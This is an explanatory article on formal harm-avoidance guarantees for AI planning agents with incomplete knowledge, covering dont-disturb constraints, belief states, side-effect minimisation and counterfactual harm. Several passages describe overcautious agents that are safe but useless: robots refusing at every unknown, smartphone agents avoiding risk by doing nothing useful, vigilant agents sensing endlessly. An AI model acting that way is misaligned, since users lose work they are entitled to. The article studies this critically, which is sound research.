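# Guaranteeing That a Planning Agent Avoids Harm When Its Knowledge Is Incomplete

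## What a guarantee of harm avoidance says

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with deciding what to do before doing it. A planning agent uses a model of the world and of its own actions to predict what each action would change, and it chooses a sequence of actions that should achieve its user's goal. Because the agent chooses the sequence before acting, engineers can inspect it and, under the right conditions, prove that carrying it out will harm nobody. However, such a proof applies only to the model, and models of the real world leave things out.

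In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) gave planners an early method for respecting safety constraints. The method made the usual assumptions of the time that the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, that nothing changes unless the agent changes it, and that every action has predictable effects. Among the open questions they listed at the end, they ranked how to weaken the assumptions of a static world and complete information as the most important.

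### States, actions and plans

*A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, 2017) gives the standard definitions, which start from a set of states, a set of actions and a function γ. For a state s and an action a, γ(s, a) is the state that results from running a in s, and it is undefined if a cannot run in s. A planning problem also includes an initial state and a set of goal states. A plan is a finite sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a goal state.

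Writing γ out as a list soon becomes impractical, because n parcels, each either at the post office or at home, give 2ⁿ states. STRIPS, the classical planning language, instead describes a state by the facts that hold in it, and an action by a precondition and an effect. The precondition lists what must hold for the action to run. The effect lists the facts that the action makes true or false, and all other facts stay the same.

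In this invented example, a hospital robot must clear a corridor. A trolley stands in the way, with its plug in a wall socket and a medical device on top. The robot does not know whether the device is supplying oxygen to a patient. The model has three facts: Plugged (the trolley's plug is in the socket), Oxygen (the device is supplying a patient) and Clear (the corridor is free). The goal is Clear.

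| Action | Precondition | Effect in the robot's model |
|---|---|---|
| Look | none | Changes nothing; reveals whether Oxygen is true |
| Unplug | Plugged is true | Plugged becomes false and the device loses power |
| Move | Plugged is false | Clear becomes true |
| CallNurse | none | A nurse puts any patient on the device onto another supply, so Oxygen becomes false |

By the definition above, Unplug followed by Move is a correct plan whether or not a patient is on the device. It is also the shortest correct plan, but it may kill a patient who is on the device. The goal and the preconditions don't rule it out, so the safety requirement must be added separately as a harm constraint, which is a formal condition that every execution must satisfy. For now, the only constraint is that Unplug never runs while Oxygen is true.

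### Four kinds of incomplete knowledge

Here the robot lacks a fact that its model can represent and that it can go and check. A wrong fact is worse than a missing one, because it gives the robot no reason to check. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) covers planning for rovers that maintain an uncrewed lunar base, where the inventory may list a spare power module that turns out to be unserviceable. The planner treats surveyed locations and routes as knowledge, but it assumes no relation between the inventory and the truth and may use the inventory only for guesses.

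The model can also misdescribe what actions do. If an infusion pump draws its power through the same trolley, Unplug has an effect that the model omits, and looking at the oxygen device will not reveal it. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do, 2011) lets the modeller mark preconditions and effects that an action might have. With K such marks there are 2ᴷ possible complete models, and the method assumes that the true one is among them. The paper distinguishes this uncertainty about the model from chance in an action's outcome. If a robot's gripper has a hidden fault that makes it fail on heavy balls, every attempt on a heavy ball fails, whereas a gripper that slips at random may succeed on the second try. The same distinction applies to harm. If there is a one per cent chance that the model of Unplug is wrong, there is a one per cent chance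 that every robot with that model has the same dangerous flaw, rather than one accident in every hundred runs.

A third kind of gap is a missing concept. If the robot's vocabulary covered trolleys, plugs and corridors but had no term for oxygen, the robot would have no open question about oxygen and would believe it knew everything relevant. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) describes decision makers who do not know the state space and are unaware of some of their own possible actions, like a first-time video-game player who thinks only of the arrow keys when eye movement also counts as an action. In *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019), the agent learns of unforeseen factors from an expert's advice. Both works aim at good behaviour in the long run, which does not guarantee the safety of people nearby before the agent learns what it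 was missing.

This gap has appeared in real machines. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) describe a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that seized the hair of a woman asleep on the floor because it classed the hair as dust. The problem emerged only once the product was in use in Asia. They add that a robot may detect an effect without recognising it as bad. For example, it may register that it has scratched a wall but have nothing in its model that marks scratches as undesirable. They consider some incompleteness inevitable in any model of a complex real setting, however much effort goes into it.

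People remain a problem because they can change things after the agent has checked them. The hospital robot may find the device idle, but a nurse could connect a patient in the seconds before Unplug runs. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) separates controllable actions, which the agent chooses, from uncontrollable ones, which originate in its environment. A proof has to put some limit on the uncontrollable ones, but it should assume little about them. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) allows people and other obstacles to move in any way up to a known maximum speed. Huang and colleagues let certain facts change by themselves a bounded number of times per run, and assume that free telemetry reports all those facts before every action. A lunar power unit can supply such telemetry, but a hospital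 ward probably cannot, at least not about who has just connected a tube.

### Belief states and three-valued knowledge

Planners have two main ways of recording ignorance about facts that the model does represent. One is the belief state, the set of all states that the agent considers possible. The hospital robot's initial belief state contains two states, one in which Plugged and Oxygen are both true and one in which only Plugged is. A statement is known when it holds in every state in the set, so the robot knows that Plugged is true but doesn't know whether Oxygen is. To predict an action's effects, the planner applies the action to each state in the set and collects the results.

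Belief states are exact but require a lot of computation. With n facts, one belief state can contain up to 2ⁿ states, and *Reasoning and Planning with Sensing Actions, Incomplete Information, and Static Causal Laws* cites high complexity even for computing what holds after a single action. An approximate state, as *A State-Based Regression Formulation for Domains with Sensing Actions and Incomplete Information* calls it, is a record that requires less computation and sorts the facts into known true, known false and unknown. Huang and colleagues use the same three values and call the record sound when every fact it marks as true or false agrees with the real state.

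In exchange for this saving, the planner loses the links between facts. Bolander's example is a father who has a parcel waiting at one of two post offices. His belief state contains two possibilities, so it implies that the parcel is at one office or the other. The three-valued record marks both offices "unknown", so it no longer shows that the parcel is at one of them. This loss errs on the side of safety. A planner that relies only on facts marked true or false may miss a safe plan, but it will not treat a guess as a fact as long as the record is sound.

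An agent can also lose knowledge. Huang and colleagues' system uses sensors to classify each intended effect of an action as verified, refuted or unverified. If an effect is unverified, the system marks the corresponding fact as unknown, even if it was previously known. For example, a robot that has pulled at a plug without seeing it leave the socket should no longer treat Plugged as true.

Bolander also distinguishes uncertainty at plan time from uncertainty at run time. While planning, the robot does not know what Look will reveal, but it will know after running Look. A plan can therefore branch on the result: the robot runs Look, runs CallNurse if Oxygen is true, and then runs Unplug and Move. Planning with sensing actions like Look is called contingent planning.

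### Under assumptions A, every execution satisfies S

A guarantee about the branching plan has the form "under assumptions A, every execution satisfies constraint S." "Every execution" covers all states in the initial belief state, all outcomes of the actions, and everything that other people might do within the limits of A. For the hospital plan, A includes at least the assumptions that Look never errs, that a nurse who gets a call always comes and switches the supply, and that nobody connects a patient between Look and Unplug. If any of these is false, the proof does not cover what happens in the corridor.

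In the infusion pump example, all three assumptions may hold and the plan may satisfy S, so the guarantee is true, but a patient can still come to harm because S covers only oxygen. A constraint that misses the harm is a separate fault from a false assumption or a mistaken proof, which is why some frameworks divide the problem into a world model, a specification and a verifier.

Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) argue in *Safe Learning in Robotics* that a safety guarantee can come only from the assumptions and structure in the formal problem. Mitsch and colleagues say the same of their proofs. A proof covers all executions of the model, possibly infinitely many, rather than only the scenarios somebody tested, but it does not establish whether the model is realistic.

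So the strength of a guarantee depends a good deal on which assumptions are left out of A. Huang and colleagues prove that their system never executes an irreversible action on a false precondition. They assume that measurements are sound, but they assume nothing about the planner, which may be a language model that hallucinates, or about the inventory, which may be entirely false. In 21,000 simulated trials with sound observations, their system executed no hazardous action, while a rule that acts on unverified assumptions executed one in 7% of the trials. The constraint, however, covers only the dangers that somebody wrote into a precondition. In the hospital table, the only precondition of Unplug is that the trolley is plugged in, so a robot that verified this would still cut off the oxygen.

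### Worst-case guarantees and probability bounds

A guarantee over every execution is a worst-case guarantee, so it fails if even one possible execution causes harm, however unlikely. Brunke and colleagues place it at the highest of three levels of safety, as a hard constraint. The middle level consists of probabilistic constraints, which must hold with at least a stated probability p. The lowest consists of soft constraints, which typically penalise violations to try to make them rare.

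A probability bound can apply to each time step or to a whole episode. The version in Brunke and colleagues' survey applies to each time step. If a robot is safe with probability 0.999 at each step and the steps are independent, it gets through 1,000 steps without a violation only about 37% of the time. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) train controllers for a humanoid robot and a drone, and they bound the whole episode. The robot must stay in the safe set from start to finish with probability at least 1 − δ. They point out that a limit on expected cost, the more common requirement in their field, is not equivalent. A limit of 0.01 expected violations per run allows one violation in every hundred runs, but also a hundred violations in one run out of ten thousand. They also acknowledge that some assumptions of their theorems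 do not hold in the version they ran on the robots, so the proof does not cover the successful flights and walks, though they are still evidence about the method.

The two kinds of guarantee can be combined. In *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026), the planner collects the most likely states until their total probability reaches a threshold θ, then requires an action's preconditions to hold in all of them. The probability of an unsafe action is then at most 1 − θ, because the excluded states have at most that much total probability. For example, if the hospital robot assigns a 97% probability to the device being idle and Unplug has the precondition "Oxygen is false", then with θ = 0.95 the set contains only the idle state, and the robot may run Unplug at a 3% risk to the patient. Raising θ to 0.99 adds the other state,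 which violates the precondition, so the robot may not run Unplug. The guarantee depends on the 97% estimate being right.

Probabilities can also apply to models. In a small example from Nguyen and colleagues, three doubtful preconditions and effects yield eight possible models, and the plan reaches its goal in six. If the models are equally likely, the plan's robustness is 0.75. If the modeller thinks one doubtful precondition is 90% likely to be real, the robustness drops to 0.55. A worst-case guarantee would require the plan to succeed in all eight models. According to Sifakis, safety-critical systems must meet a failure rate of around 10⁻⁸ per hour of operation, which AI components alone cannot currently guarantee.

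### Safety, progress and doing nothing

None of these guarantees ensures that the agent will make progress. Sifakis distinguishes invariant goals, which an agent must respect at all times, from transient goals, which it reaches and can then set aside. Invariant goals prevent bad outcomes and transient goals ensure progress, but neither kind does both. Mitsch and colleagues accordingly prove two kinds of theorem about their ground robots. One shows that no execution leads to a collision for which the robot is to blame, and the other shows that the robot can still reach its destination.

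Because of this separation, a robot that never moves satisfies "Unplug never runs while Oxygen is true", along with any other constraint that only forbids actions. It is provably safe but useless, and a safety score may not show the difference. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight AI agents that operate smartphones on 700 risky moments, such as a payment screen that the user had not authorised, and scored 684 of them. The agent AutoGLM 9B avoided the unsafe action in 90.5% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 89.6%, but Gemini chose the safe action in 62.0% of cases and AutoGLM in only 19.0%. In another 71.5%, AutoGLM avoided the unsafe action without doing anything useful, for instance by tapping somewhere irrelevant. Tang and colleagues warn that this kind of harmlessness may disappear as soon as the agent becomes more capable.

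Waiting can also cause harm. If a resuscitation team has to get through the corridor, a robot that stands beside the trolley contributes to the injury. One repair is to set a deadline, such as requiring the corridor to be clear within five minutes. Requiring only that it eventually be clear is too weak, because no finite delay violates that requirement. A planner can treat the deadline as one more constraint that every execution must satisfy, and the empty plan violates it. For some initial states, though, there may be no plan that meets both constraints, and the guarantee has to exclude those states by assumption or specify what the robot does in them.

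Mitsch and colleagues met the same difficulty with moving robots. Their weaker standard, passive safety, requires only that the robot be stationary when a collision happens, so the robot may stop in the path of something that can no longer brake. Their stronger standard requires the robot to leave others enough room to avoid it. To prove that it does, they also had to assume that the others have a minimum braking power and a maximum reaction time.

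Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. Weld and Etzioni turned part of the ban on causing injury into planning constraints but largely left out the duty to prevent harm. They argued that any attempt to formalise that duty runs into trouble when an agent lacks complete information, because the agent might refuse useful work and spend all its time sensing for dangers it could avert. A hospital robot, for example, would have reason to inspect every plug on the ward before moving any trolleys.

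## Stating the harm constraint

A harm constraint can take several forms, and the more expressive ones take a lot of computation to check. If a utility function ranks every possible state, the planner has to find the best plan rather than any acceptable one, and in the worst case it has to examine every plan. If the constraint is written in a general logic of time, the planner could try to prove each action harmless before running it, but Weld and Etzioni judged this intractable. They chose a narrower language with two kinds of constraint, dont-disturb and restore, so that an ordinary planner could check for harm while building a plan.

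### Dont-disturb and restore

Both kinds of constraint take a logical sentence C that should stay true. Weld and Etzioni's main example is for a software agent that manages files:

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

The symbol ∨ means "or", and f stands for any file. The sentence is true of a file if the file has a copy on tape or still exists, so the agent must not delete a file that has no backup.

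Let W₀ describe the world at the start and Wⱼ the world after the plan's j-th action. A plan of n actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every j from 1 to n and every substitution θ of particular objects for the variables in C:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

Here ⊨ means "entails", and Cθ is the sentence C applied to particular objects, such as the file paper.tex. If the plan leaves the order of some actions open, every permitted order must satisfy the constraint.

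Because of the "if" clause, the constraint forbids only new violations. Suppose an agent must keep all of a user's files protected from other readers, and one file is already readable when the agent starts. The agent need not protect that file, but it may not expose any others. Weld and Etzioni wanted this so that constraints could never contradict each other. Constraints that required C to be true over some period could conflict, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a set of them is consistent. Any set of dont-disturb constraints is consistent, because an agent that does nothing makes no sentence false.

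*Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) studies a stricter rule, under which a condition φ must be false throughout the plan. If φ is already true at the start, no plan satisfies the rule, so a robot that finds a patient cut off from oxygen could not even call for help. Dont-disturb lets the robot act, but it compares every later state with the start, so the robot could reconnect the patient and then disconnect them again without violating the constraint.

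Restore is weaker. It applies only to the state Wₙ at the end of the plan, and it gives way to the goal G:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

For example, restore(compressed(f)) lets an agent decompress old mail files to search them, provided that it compresses them again afterwards. If the user's goal requires a file to end up uncompressed, the goal takes precedence. Weld and Etzioni ranked the two constraints differently because they treated tidiness as a background wish that a direct order can override, and safety as a limit on which orders the agent may obey. If the only way to free disk space is to delete a valuable file without a backup, the agent should refuse.

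Injuries therefore belong under dont-disturb. Under a restore constraint, the hospital robot could unplug the trolley, move it and plug it in again elsewhere. The final state would satisfy the constraint, even though the patient had gone without oxygen while the trolley was unplugged.

The planner also provides a weaker guarantee for restore. It first finds a safe plan for the goal, then adds clean-up goals and drops any it can't achieve. If it chose an action whose effects can't be cleaned up, it doesn't go back and try a cleaner one. Weld and Etzioni did not encounter this problem in the cases they investigated, which they attribute partly to most actions there being reversible.

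### The violation test and the four repairs

Whenever the planner considers adding an action, it compares each effect E with each dont-disturb constraint C and computes violation(E, C), the condition under which E would make C false. If the effect is ¬P and the constraint is P ∨ Q, the result is ¬Q, since making P false violates the constraint only if Q is also false. A result of "false" means there is no conflict, and "true" means the effect always violates the constraint.

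Each test takes time proportional to e × c, where e is the number of literals (facts or negated facts) in the action's effects and c is the number in the constraint. With five effect literals and four constraint literals, a test takes about 20 comparisons, regardless of how many states the world has. If the result is anything other than "false", the planner must choose one of four repairs.

| Repair | When it is available | What the planner does | Time it takes |
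|---|---|---|---|
| Disavow | E was already true at the start | Adds the action | Linear in the size of the initial state |
| Confront | The action causes E only when a condition S holds | Adds the action, with a new subgoal that S be false when it runs | Linear in the size of S |
| Evade | Another fact can keep C true despite E | Adds the action, with a new subgoal that secures that fact | The time to work the fact back through the action |
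| Refuse | Always | Leaves the action out and looks for another | Constant |

Suppose the user tells the file agent to bring disk use below 90%, and the planner considers deleting paper.tex, which has no backup. The effect is ¬isa(paper.tex, file), and the violation test returns ¬written.to.tape(paper.tex). The planner cannot disavow the effect, because the file exists. Nor can it confront the effect, because the delete command removes the file unconditionally. It can evade the violation by copying the file to tape first, or refuse and look for something else to delete.

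The test takes little computation, but its effect on the whole search is harder to predict. Refusing options leaves fewer to explore, which may speed up the planner. It may also force the planner to search much deeper for a safe plan, or cause it never to halt.

### The repairs when facts are unknown

Weld and Etzioni assume complete information, which the hospital robot doesn't have. The robot's constraint is dont-disturb(Plugged ∨ ¬Oxygen). For the action Unplug, the violation test returns Oxygen, and the robot doesn't know whether Oxygen is true.

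To disavow an effect, the planner must know whether it was already true at the start. Suppose another constraint protects the rail that keeps a patient from falling out of bed, and the robot does not know whether the rail is up. Lowering it is harmless only if it is already down. A robot that distinguishes "unknown" from "false" cannot disavow the effect, so it has to check the rail or refuse to lower it. However, *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, by Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, explains that classical planners treat any fact missing from their list of true facts as false, as a database does. If "the rail is up" is missing from the list, such a planner concludes that the rail is already down, disavows the effect and lowers the rail.

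The formal definition has the same flaw. If W₀ does not entail that the rail is up, the "if" clause is not satisfied and the constraint gives no protection. The planner can fix this by applying the definition separately to every state it considers possible, as belief-state planners do.

Confronting requires knowledge of the condition S. If the oxygen device has a battery, unplugging it may cut off the patient's oxygen only when the battery is flat. A robot that can't read the battery gauge needs an action that leaves the battery charged whatever its level was before. The robot also needs a correct model of the effect. If a worn relay can also stop the device and the model omits this, the robot can make sure the battery is charged and still cut off the patient's oxygen by unplugging the device.

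Evading works better when the agent's knowledge is incomplete, because the agent can often make a fact true without checking whether it already is. An agent that does not know whether paper.tex is on tape can simply copy it again. The hospital robot can run CallNurse without running Look, since CallNurse makes Oxygen false either way. This depends on Weld and Etzioni's other assumptions, that actions have deterministic effects and that the world is static. If the tape drive fails silently, or somebody connects a new patient after the nurse has left, the evasion fails and the agent has no reason to notice.

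Refusing requires no further facts, so it is the natural default when the planner cannot justify any other repair. It protects people from gaps in the robot's facts, but only if the violation test finds a threat, which it cannot do for effects missing from the model. The model omits the infusion pump, for example, so the test has no effect to examine, returns "false", and no repair starts. A robot that refuses at every unknown will also often leave the corridor blocked.

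### Minimising all side effects

Somebody also has to write each dont-disturb constraint. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, list six reasons why people leave things out when they tell a planner what they want:

- They don't realise that a side effect can happen.
- They misunderstand what a term in the model refers to.
- They don't know all the terms that the model contains.
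- The model has no term for the side effect.
- The model wrongly shows the side effect to be impossible.
- They expect the machine to use common sense.

An alternative is to tell the planner to change as little as possible. Klassen and McIlraith's group formalised this for classical planning. If s₀ is the initial state, γ(s₀, π) is the state after plan π and d measures the distance between two states, the planner should choose, among the plans that reach the goal, one that minimises

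d(γ(s₀, π), s₀)

The simplest distance is the number of facts outside the goal that the plan changed. Klassen and colleagues minimize this number by adding bookkeeping steps to the planning problem. Once the plan has reached the goal, the planner must tick off every fact outside the goal. Ticking off a changed fact adds a penalty of 1, and ticking off an unchanged one adds nothing. They prove that the solution with the lowest total penalty contains a plan with the fewest side effects.

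This helps with facts that the model contains but nobody thought to mention. It cannot help if the model has no term for an effect or wrongly rules it out. It also ignores how bad a change is. In the hospital example, if a patient is on the device, Unplug followed by Move changes one fact that the goal did not ask for, Plugged. If the agent calls the nurse first, the plan changes two, because Oxygen also becomes false. A planner that minimizes the number of changes would therefore skip the call and cut off the patient's oxygen. The engineers could add a fact for the patient's breathing and give it a large weight, but they would have to identify the harm first, and they could then write a constraint against it instead.

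Klassen and colleagues' better measure of a bad side effect is what it prevents others from doing. The planner receives a set H of pairs, each consisting of a goal Ĝ and an agent i who might want to achieve it afterwards, with a weight w for each pair. Every goal in H must be achievable at the start. The planner then minimises

Σ w(Ĝ, i), summed over the pairs in H for which i can no longer achieve Ĝ from γ(s₀, π)

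They call the result a goal-preserving plan. If each weight is the probability that a given agent acts next and has a given goal, the plan maximises the chance that the next agent can still achieve its goal. Under a stricter version, the policy-preserving plan, there is also a loss when the other agent can still reach its goal but its existing way of doing so no longer works.

In the test domain, a robot truck leaks oil on every square it crosses, and animals cannot enter an oily square. The truck can clean at most three squares. Two animals have three goals between them, including a raccoon's goal of reaching a fountain.

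| Method | Unrequested changes | Animal goals blocked | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard plan | 17 | 3 of 3 | 0.5 s |
| Fewest changes | 13 | 3 of 3 | 20.2 s |
| Goal-preserving | not reported | 1 of 3 | 38.0 s |

Counting changes led to four fewer of them but didn't help any of the animals. It did better elsewhere, cutting the changes in one warehouse problem from 14 to 10 and the blocked goals from two to none.

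None of these objectives is a harm constraint, because even the best plan may score above zero, as the truck's did when it blocked one animal. A weighted sum also allows trade-offs between harms. With equal weights, a plan that stops one patient from breathing scores better than one that stops two visitors from reaching the vending machine. To get a guarantee, the engineers could put the goals that matter for safety in a separate set and reject every plan that scores above zero on it. The robot could then prove, within its model, that everyone whose goals are in the set can still achieve them after it has finished. The proof would not cover goals outside the set, and Klassen and colleagues warn that a robot may disrupt those goals even more while protecting the ones in the set.

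It would also miss harm that occurs during the plan and is over by the end. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*, Klassen and McIlraith give the example of somebody who leaves the front door open while buying groceries and locks it on returning. They propose adding up the distances from the initial state over all the states that the plan passes through, which favours plans whose side effects are brief, but they leave the computation to future work. Even with this sum, a short interruption of a patient's oxygen would add little to the total, whereas dont-disturb checks the state after every action and would forbid the interruption.

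### Learning side effects from feedback

If nobody can list the bad effects in advance, people can point them out once they see the agent at work. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, have the agent learn a penalty for side effects and then plan again with that penalty in its model. The model is a Markov decision process, in which actions have probabilistic outcomes and earn rewards, and the agent looks for a policy, a rule that gives an action for each state. If V(π) is the expected task reward of policy π and V* is the best achievable, the agent

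minimises the expected penalty, subject to V(π) ≥ V* − δ

The slack δ is how much task performance the user will give up to avoid side effects. The task takes priority over avoiding side effects, whereas dont-disturb puts them in the opposite order. If the hospital robot's reward is time saved, the slack is five minutes, and calling the nurse takes ten, then the robot will unplug the patient, however large the penalty.

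The method can also compute the smallest slack that avoids side effects altogether. It solves the task once with all actions and once without the harmful ones, and takes the difference in expected reward. If the task is impossible without the harmful actions, it returns infinity. Saisubramanian and colleagues prove that the result is the minimum, but the proof assumes that the agent already knows which actions cause side effects. In practice it has to learn that from feedback, and every source of feedback has its own blind spots:

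- A person who approves or rejects single actions may find them hard to judge out of context. If the person rejects only severe effects, the agent never learns about mild ones.
- A person who watches the robot and corrects it teaches it with few examples but has to watch constantly.
- Demonstrations tell the agent nothing about states that the demonstrator never visited.
- An agent that explores by itself learns about harm by causing it, so Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest a simulator for risky settings.

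They limit the method to effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical. In their driving tests, splashing a pedestrian carries a penalty of 10, and driving fast through any other puddle carries a penalty of 5. Penalties are a reasonable way to treat wet clothes, but they offer no protection against injuries until somebody has given relevant feedback. Even then, the agent may cause an injury and accept the penalty.

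Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues come closer to a constraint in *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*. They consider side effects that depend on a whole run rather than on one action, such as a car often splashing people. The agent learns a small state machine from runs that people have labelled by severity, and the machine uses a run's history to predict how severe its side effects will be. The agent then maximises its task reward under two kinds of limit. The loss of reward may not exceed a slack ζ, and the expected frequency of each category c of side effect, with later events counting for less, may not exceed a threshold α_c. A user can set a very low threshold for the worst category, but the limit applies to the frequency the machine predicts, and Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that the machine may not be fully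 accurate.

Asking before acting offers more protection than learning afterwards. In their earlier survey, Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh in which the agent treats every feature it is unsure about as locked. The agent first looks for a policy that changes no locked features. If there is none, it asks a person which ones it may change. A later version stops the agent if side effects are unavoidable. Saisubramanian and colleagues count stopping as a drawback when the agent should finish the task regardless, but it is usually the better default when the side effect is an injury. As long as the model is right about what each action changes, the agent alters no locked feature without permission. However, the agent can't lock or ask about a feature that its model lacks, such as oxygen.

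### Harm through inaction

All the constraints so far limit what the agent itself does. Weld and Etzioni call an agent vigilant if it also prevents people from harming themselves, and they consider programs that ask whether the user really wants to delete all their files a primitive example. They propose giving dont-disturb and restore an extra argument that names whose actions the constraint covers. If the argument is "self", the constraint works as before. If it is "Sam", the agent tries to stop Sam from violating the constraint and cleans up after Sam. If it is "everyone", the agent does the same for all agents.

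They then raised three objections to their own proposal. First, the agent might keep sensing for dangers endlessly. Second, it has no representation of what other people are trying to do, so it might undo changes they want or start tidying while they are still working. Third, they expected users to find such an agent extremely annoying.

The extended constraints are also harder to combine than dont-disturb constraints, because duties to rescue people can conflict when two people are in danger in different places.

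Alvarez, Berge and colleagues (2017) met several of these problems in *Implementing Asimov's First Law of Robotics*, when they built a simulated robot with a duty to prevent harm. A person and a robot move at the same speed, one square at a time, around a 15 × 15 grid in which some squares contain lava. The robot does not know where the person is going. It sees only which way they are facing and how close they are to lava. Six squares away counts as low danger, and four or fewer counts as high. When the robot judges the person to be in danger, it leaves its own route and blocks their path. In one scenario it intercepted the person in time and then continued to its own goal.

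In a variation, the person's route passed close to lava but never crossed it, and the robot tried to stop them anyway. Alvarez and colleagues also point out that a person could reach lava by a zigzag path without ever facing it. A robot that reacts only at short range may be too late to help, while one that reacts at long range interferes with people who are safe. Asimov's First Law does not count such interference as harm, so a robot could comply by never letting its owners leave the house. Ordering the robot to stop the rescue would not help, because the First Law overrides the Second, which requires robots to obey people.

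In a smaller grid with two people, the robot went first to whoever was in greater danger and, in a tie, to whoever came last in its list. In one run it failed to save the second person. Alvarez and colleagues describe individual runs rather than success rates, so the experiment shows that these failures happen but not how often.

They also ask whether a robot that tries to save somebody and fails has broken the law. Engineers who want a guarantee have to settle this in advance. The robot cannot ensure that nobody ever comes to harm, because that depends on what other people do. A requirement to call a nurse within ten seconds of an oxygen alarm depends on the robot and its equipment, and a planner can check it like any other deadline, although it covers only the emergencies that trigger the alarm.

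## Deciding whether an action causes harm

To decide whether an action causes harm, the planner needs a causal model that predicts what would have happened if the robot had acted differently. A list of forbidden changes cannot determine whether the robot caused a patient's oxygen to fail, because the oxygen can also fail for unrelated reasons. The list also cannot determine whether the robot does harm when it inflicts a small injury to prevent a large one.

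### A causal model of the corridor

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model, and equations determine the rest. For the hospital robot, let Patient be 1 if a patient depends on the oxygen device, Battery be 1 if the device's battery is charged, and Unplug be 1 if the robot pulls the plug. Two equations give the consequences, where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and":

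Supply = ¬Unplug ∨ Battery

Injury = Patient ∧ ¬Supply

Patient and Battery are exogenous. To predict an action's effect, the planner sets Unplug to 0 or 1 and solves the equations. If a patient is on the device and the battery is flat, Unplug = 1 gives Supply = 0 and Injury = 1.

To evaluate a counterfactual, the planner must also work out which exogenous values fit what happened. Suppose that the robot has pulled the plug and a patient has been injured. Only Patient = 1 and Battery = 0 fit these facts. The planner keeps those values, sets Unplug to 0 and recomputes. Injury becomes 0, so the patient would not have been injured if the robot had left the plug alone.

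### Harm as a comparison with a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this comparison into a measure. They start from the most widely accepted philosophical account, on which an action harms a person if that person would have been better off without it. In place of "without it" they put a specific default action ā, which whoever applies the definition must choose. If the agent took action a and the outcome was y, the harm is

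h(a, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, y) × max{0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y)}, summed over the possible outcomes y*

U is the person's utility, and P(Y_ā = y* | a, y) is the probability that the default action would have led to y*, given what actually happened. Taking the maximum with zero excludes the cases in which the default action would have been no better. Before acting, the agent averages h over the outcomes it expects.

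The main example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Survival is 80% either way, because half of the patients treatment 1 doesn't cure recover on their own. If the default is no treatment, treatment 1 harms nobody, since everyone who dies after it would have died anyway. Half of the patients treatment 2 kills would have survived untreated, so its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10.

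Richens and colleagues prove that an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals its gain in expected utility over the default. Both treatments raise expected utility by 0.30. Treatment 1 has an expected benefit of 0.30 and no harm, while treatment 2 has an expected benefit of 0.40 and an expected harm of 0.10. An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between them.

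Engineers could teach the agent to avoid treatment 2 by penalising deaths that follow it, but this works only while the facts about the treatments stay the same. Richens and colleagues consider all objectives that depend only on actions and outcomes, including those learned from human feedback. They prove that, under mild conditions on the person's preferences, for each such objective the environment can change in a way that may lead the agent to do needless harm, even if it retrains after the change. Harm is needless if another action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm.

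Their own agent maximises U − λh, where λ sets its aversion to harm. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, built from trial data, a dose slightly below the most effective one cuts expected harm by 90% and reduces the effect by only 2%. A large enough benefit can still outweigh the harm penalty, however. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) comes closer to a harm constraint. It covers systems that advise human experts, which cause harm when an expert who would have been right without the advice is wrong with it. The method looks for settings that keep expected harm below a limit α chosen by the user.

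### When something else would have done the damage

Suppose the battery is flat, a patient is on the device, and the robot pulls the plug one second before a power cut. If the robot had left the plug alone, the patient would have suffered the same injury, so by the formula above the robot did no harm. Philosophers call such cases pre-emption. A planner that used the formula as its constraint could unplug a patient whenever it predicted a power cut.

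Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, deal with pre-emption by using a more refined definition of causation. An action a, rather than an alternative a′, caused an outcome o, rather than o′, under these conditions:

- **AC1:** Both a and o happened.
- **AC2:** For some set of other variables, possibly empty, the outcome is o′ if a′ replaces a while those variables keep their actual values.
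- **AC3:** No part of a is superfluous.

The action harmed a person if two further conditions hold, and it strictly harmed them if a third does too:

- **H1:** The utility of o is below a default utility d.
- **H2:** The action, rather than some a′, caused o rather than an outcome with higher utility.
- **H3:** In fact, a′ would not have led to anything worse than o.

To apply this to the power cut, the model needs to record what stopped the device:

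ByRobot = Unplug

ByCut = Cut ∧ ¬ByRobot

Injury = Patient ∧ (ByRobot ∨ ByCut)

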